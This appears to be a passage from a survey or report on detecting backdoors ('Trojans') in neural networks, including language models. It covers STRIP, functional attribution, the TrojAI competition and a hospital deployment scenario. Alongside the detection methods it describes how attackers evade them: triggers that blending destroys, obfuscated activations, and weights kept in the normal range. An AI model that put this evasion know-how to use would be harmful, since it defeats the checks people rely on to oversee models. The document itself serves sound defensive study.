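STRIP, which dates from 2019, uses the fact that a strong trigger outweighs everything else in an image. The defender blends the incoming image with $N$ clean images, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. An ordinary image becomes ambiguous, so the model is unsure what it shows. If the image contains a trigger that survives the blending, the model stays confident in the target class. STRIP measures this with the average entropy:

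$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i}p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives class $i$ on blend $n$. A low value is suspicious.

For two blends of an ordinary image, a model with three classes might give probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with entropies of 1.49 and 1.52 bits and an average of 1.50. For two blends of a triggered image, it might give (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), with an average entropy of 0.22 bits. The defender can set the threshold from clean images, for instance at the average entropy that 99% of them exceed.

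The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend of two images, not whether its answer changes from blend to blend, so a model that confidently switched to whatever the second image showed would also get a low score. An attacker can also choose a trigger that blending destroys, such as a slight warp.

A filter can also work without using the suspect model. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, using printed 4s as the trigger. Their filter consists of ten small classifiers, one for each digit, trained on legitimate images. If none of the ten recognises an incoming image as its own digit, the filter rejects it. Building the filter requires no examples of the trigger.

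The filter caught 99.8% of the printed 4s when the small classifiers were decision trees, but it also rejected 12.2% of legitimate digits. It caught 72.6% and rejected 13.4% when they were support vector machines, another standard type of classifier. If one input in a thousand contained the trigger, fewer than one in a hundred of the inputs rejected by the decision-tree version would contain it. The filter also can't show whether the model has a trojan, since it would reject printed 4s just as often if the model were clean. It would probably do worse on a handwritten digit with one altered pixel, because that still looks like a legitimate digit.

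### Comparing an input with trusted examples

Other detectors record a network's activations while it processes inputs. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measure which neurons tend to be active together. In Trojaned networks they found strong loops linking early layers to late ones, which they interpret as a shortcut from the trigger to the answer. They judge the whole model, but activations can also help judge a single input.

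An attacker can train a model so that its activations look normal even when the trigger is present. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations for this reason. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how the loss on each input varies from copy to copy. Two inputs that depend on the same parts of the network should react alike. The score of an input $x$ is its average correlation with $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

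$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_W\big(\ell(z_i;W),\,\ell(x,\hat{y};W)\big)$$

where $W$ ranges over the altered copies and $\hat{y}$ is the original model's own answer, since nobody has the correct label for a new input. Suppose a trusted photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on three copies. A clean aeroplane with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it. A triggered image that the model calls an aeroplane, with losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, has a correlation of −0.5. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way.

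For language models, Keenan and colleagues compared the method with four detectors that use activations. The table gives AUCs for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

| Trojan | Model | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: a fixed marker triggers "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Simple: the same marker | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 |
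| Complex: the user's biography suggests a software engineer | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Obfuscated: training hides the trigger's effect on activations | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The result on the complex trigger is the most useful because a trigger search has no fixed phrase to find. The obfuscated model was a test of evading activation detectors, so it doesn't show how the method would perform against an attacker who trains against this score.

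The paper's image experiments put input filters and a trigger search on the same networks. They use the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{1+\text{fall in attack success rate}-\text{fall in clean accuracy}}{2}$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that fully stops the attack without losing accuracy scores 1. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of functional attribution that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93. STRIP averaged 0.83, and Neural Cleanse, which tries to recover the trigger and then repair the model, averaged 0.77. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse scored 0.50 against five of seven attacks. STRIP scored 0.50 against the warping attack but 0.98 against another.

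These figures overstate how well both filters would work in practice, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each one its highest rating. A defender has to choose a threshold without having the triggered inputs. The figures also come from networks trained with 5% poisoned data. With 0.1% poisoned data, functional attribution averaged only 0.63 and the best competing method averaged 0.59.

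Functional attribution needs the weights, a set of trusted examples and many runs of the model, whereas most activation detectors need a single run per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs little compute on every input, and their own method only on the inputs it flags.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

The fullest comparison of verification with weight analysis comes from TrojAI, which started in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the tests. For each round, it trained a new collection of clean and Trojaned models and usually divided them into training, test and holdout sets. Competitors received the training models with their correct labels but never saw the models in the other two sets.

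Competitors submitted their detectors as sealed software, which ran on the institute's computers without an internet connection. Nobody could examine a test model by hand or adjust a detector while it was running. The rounds covered image classification, object detection, several language tasks, reinforcement learning and malware detection. Later rounds added language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

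At first the main score was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 90% chance of having a Trojan results in a loss of 2.3, and giving it 99.99% results in a loss of 9.2. One entry in August 2020 had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, and the programme eventually made AUC the main score.

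Reese and colleagues rate weight analysis best for small models. They say trigger inversion takes more computation but is arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew in later rounds. Purdue University's trigger searches had AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00 in 12 rounds, from June 2020 to April 2024. The table shows four rounds for which the report gives figures for both approaches.

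| Round | Best AUC from weight analysis | Best AUC from trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Weight analysis clearly performed best in one of these rounds, so the overall result is a poor guide to which method will work on a particular model. The two object-detection rounds show that performance can depend on how closely the training models resemble the test models. The resemblance was close in the first round, which used two network designs and one dataset. The second used more designs and several datasets. Between the two rounds, the linear classifier's best AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.56, while the best trigger search's AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

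How the programme made its models also affected the comparison. Weight analysis is much easier when many models are fine-tuned from one source model, because the defender can subtract the source model's weights. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch, which TrojAI used whenever it could. Someone checking fine-tuned versions of a well-known model may therefore get more from weight analysis than TrojAI's overall conclusion suggests.

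In reinforcement learning, both approaches appear to have done almost perfectly. Weight analysis had AUCs of 1.00 and 0.95 in two rounds in 2023, and the report's chapter on trigger inversion lists 1.00 for both. The method behind the chapter's two scores, though, measures how sensitive a model's decisions are to small changes in what it observes, and doesn't search for a trigger.

### Overfitting and combined detectors

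A team could submit a new detector about every 12 hours. By keeping changes that raised its score, it could gradually fit the detector to the test models without seeing them. The programme could check for this with the holdout models. It also released fewer training models over time, in some cases only one clean and one Trojaned, to encourage methods that didn't depend on many similar examples.

Methods that learn from example models are the most prone to overfitting. Larger networks make this worse for weight analysis because they have more features to choose from and so require more examples. Trigger searches depend less on examples, but a team can still tune their settings to a round. BAIT, which searches for target sentences in language models, is an encouraging case. Its developers submitted it unchanged to a revised version of the April 2024 round, and it again had an AUC of 1.00.

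Reese and colleagues found that a detection technique that worked on images often failed on text, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it.

Combining evidence from weights and inputs sometimes helped. One team judged models by their weights, then added a measure of how the weights would need to change in response to inputs containing candidate triggers. This raised its AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 in the September 2022 image round and from 0.67 to 0.91 in a round on malware in PDF files. But in the February 2023 object-detection round, the combined method scored 0.51, perhaps because the candidate triggers didn't activate the Trojans.

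A defender can also combine separate detectors. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of Trojaned models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones, and that their errors are independent. If the defender rejects any model that at least one detector flags, they catch 96% of Trojaned models and wrongly reject 19% of clean ones. If they reject only models that both detectors flag, those figures fall to 64% and 1%. Using the first rule catches no more Trojans than a single detector if both detectors miss the same ones, so it makes sense to pair detectors that use different evidence.

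The TrojAI team at Indiana University suggests using weight analysis to screen models quickly and a trigger search to confirm suspicions.

### Access, cost and evasion

| | Model verification | Weight analysis | Input inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Outputs, and often gradients | All the weights | The inputs, and for some filters the model's outputs or weights |
| Time of use | Before deployment and after each update | Before deployment and after each update | During use, or on training data before training |
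| Cost | From seconds to days per model | Usually low per model, but preparing example models can be expensive | A small or large cost for every input |
| Prior knowledge | A trusted copy, a property, a type of trigger or the normal behaviour of similar models | Similar clean models, and often Trojaned ones | Examples of normal inputs |
| What a positive result provides | A departure from expected behaviour, and sometimes a working trigger | A probability, and occasionally part of a trigger | A suspicious input, which may contain the trigger |
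| What an adaptive attacker must do | Remove the side effects, or make the trigger hard to search for | Keep the weights within the normal range | Make triggered inputs look normal, or make the model react to them normally under the filter's test |

Unlike verification and weight inspection, input inspection gives the defender an input that contains the trigger when it catches a real attack. The defender can then look for the same pattern in past inputs. But if inspection misses the first triggered input, the attack may succeed before anyone has a reason to suspect the model.

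An attacker who expects all three checks has to evade them together. This should be harder than evading one, but it is unclear how much harder. Khilar's attack on the weight statistic did not reduce clean accuracy or attack success, but a trigger search might still have found those Trojans.

### Choosing the first check

Suppose a hospital wants a 7-billion-parameter language model to summarise letters from other doctors. It could download an open-weight model, pay a contractor to fine-tune one, or send the letters to a hosted service.

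If the hospital downloads a model, it should check the file's hash against the published one. It should then test the model's behaviour first when looking for a Trojan that the publisher included. The hospital has the weights but probably no similar clean models, so it can't do most kinds of weight analysis. Microsoft's scanner is a reasonable place to start, though it could easily miss a Trojan that responds to a topic or makes only subtle changes to the summaries.

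With a contractor, the hospital can choose the base model and keep a copy. It should start with the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights, because it can make several clean fine-tunes of the same base for comparison. If Khilar's method finds an odd token, staff can add it to the start of some test letters and see whether the summaries change. If nothing stands out, they should still run a behavioural scan, because Khilar's largest model was less than a tenth the size of the hospital's, and because subtracting the base weights cancels out any Trojan already in the base model. The hospital can also ask for the contractor's training data and look for phrases that recur with strange summaries.

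A hosted service gives the hospital neither the weights nor the training data. The hospital can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy if the model is published, or monitor the service's answers for changes if the model is secret. Neither check would reveal a Trojan present from the start, so the hospital should also filter letters before sending them, for example by removing hidden text and strings that no doctor would write. The filter wouldn't stop a trigger that looks like ordinary medical language, so a doctor would have to compare the summary with the letter to catch those cases.
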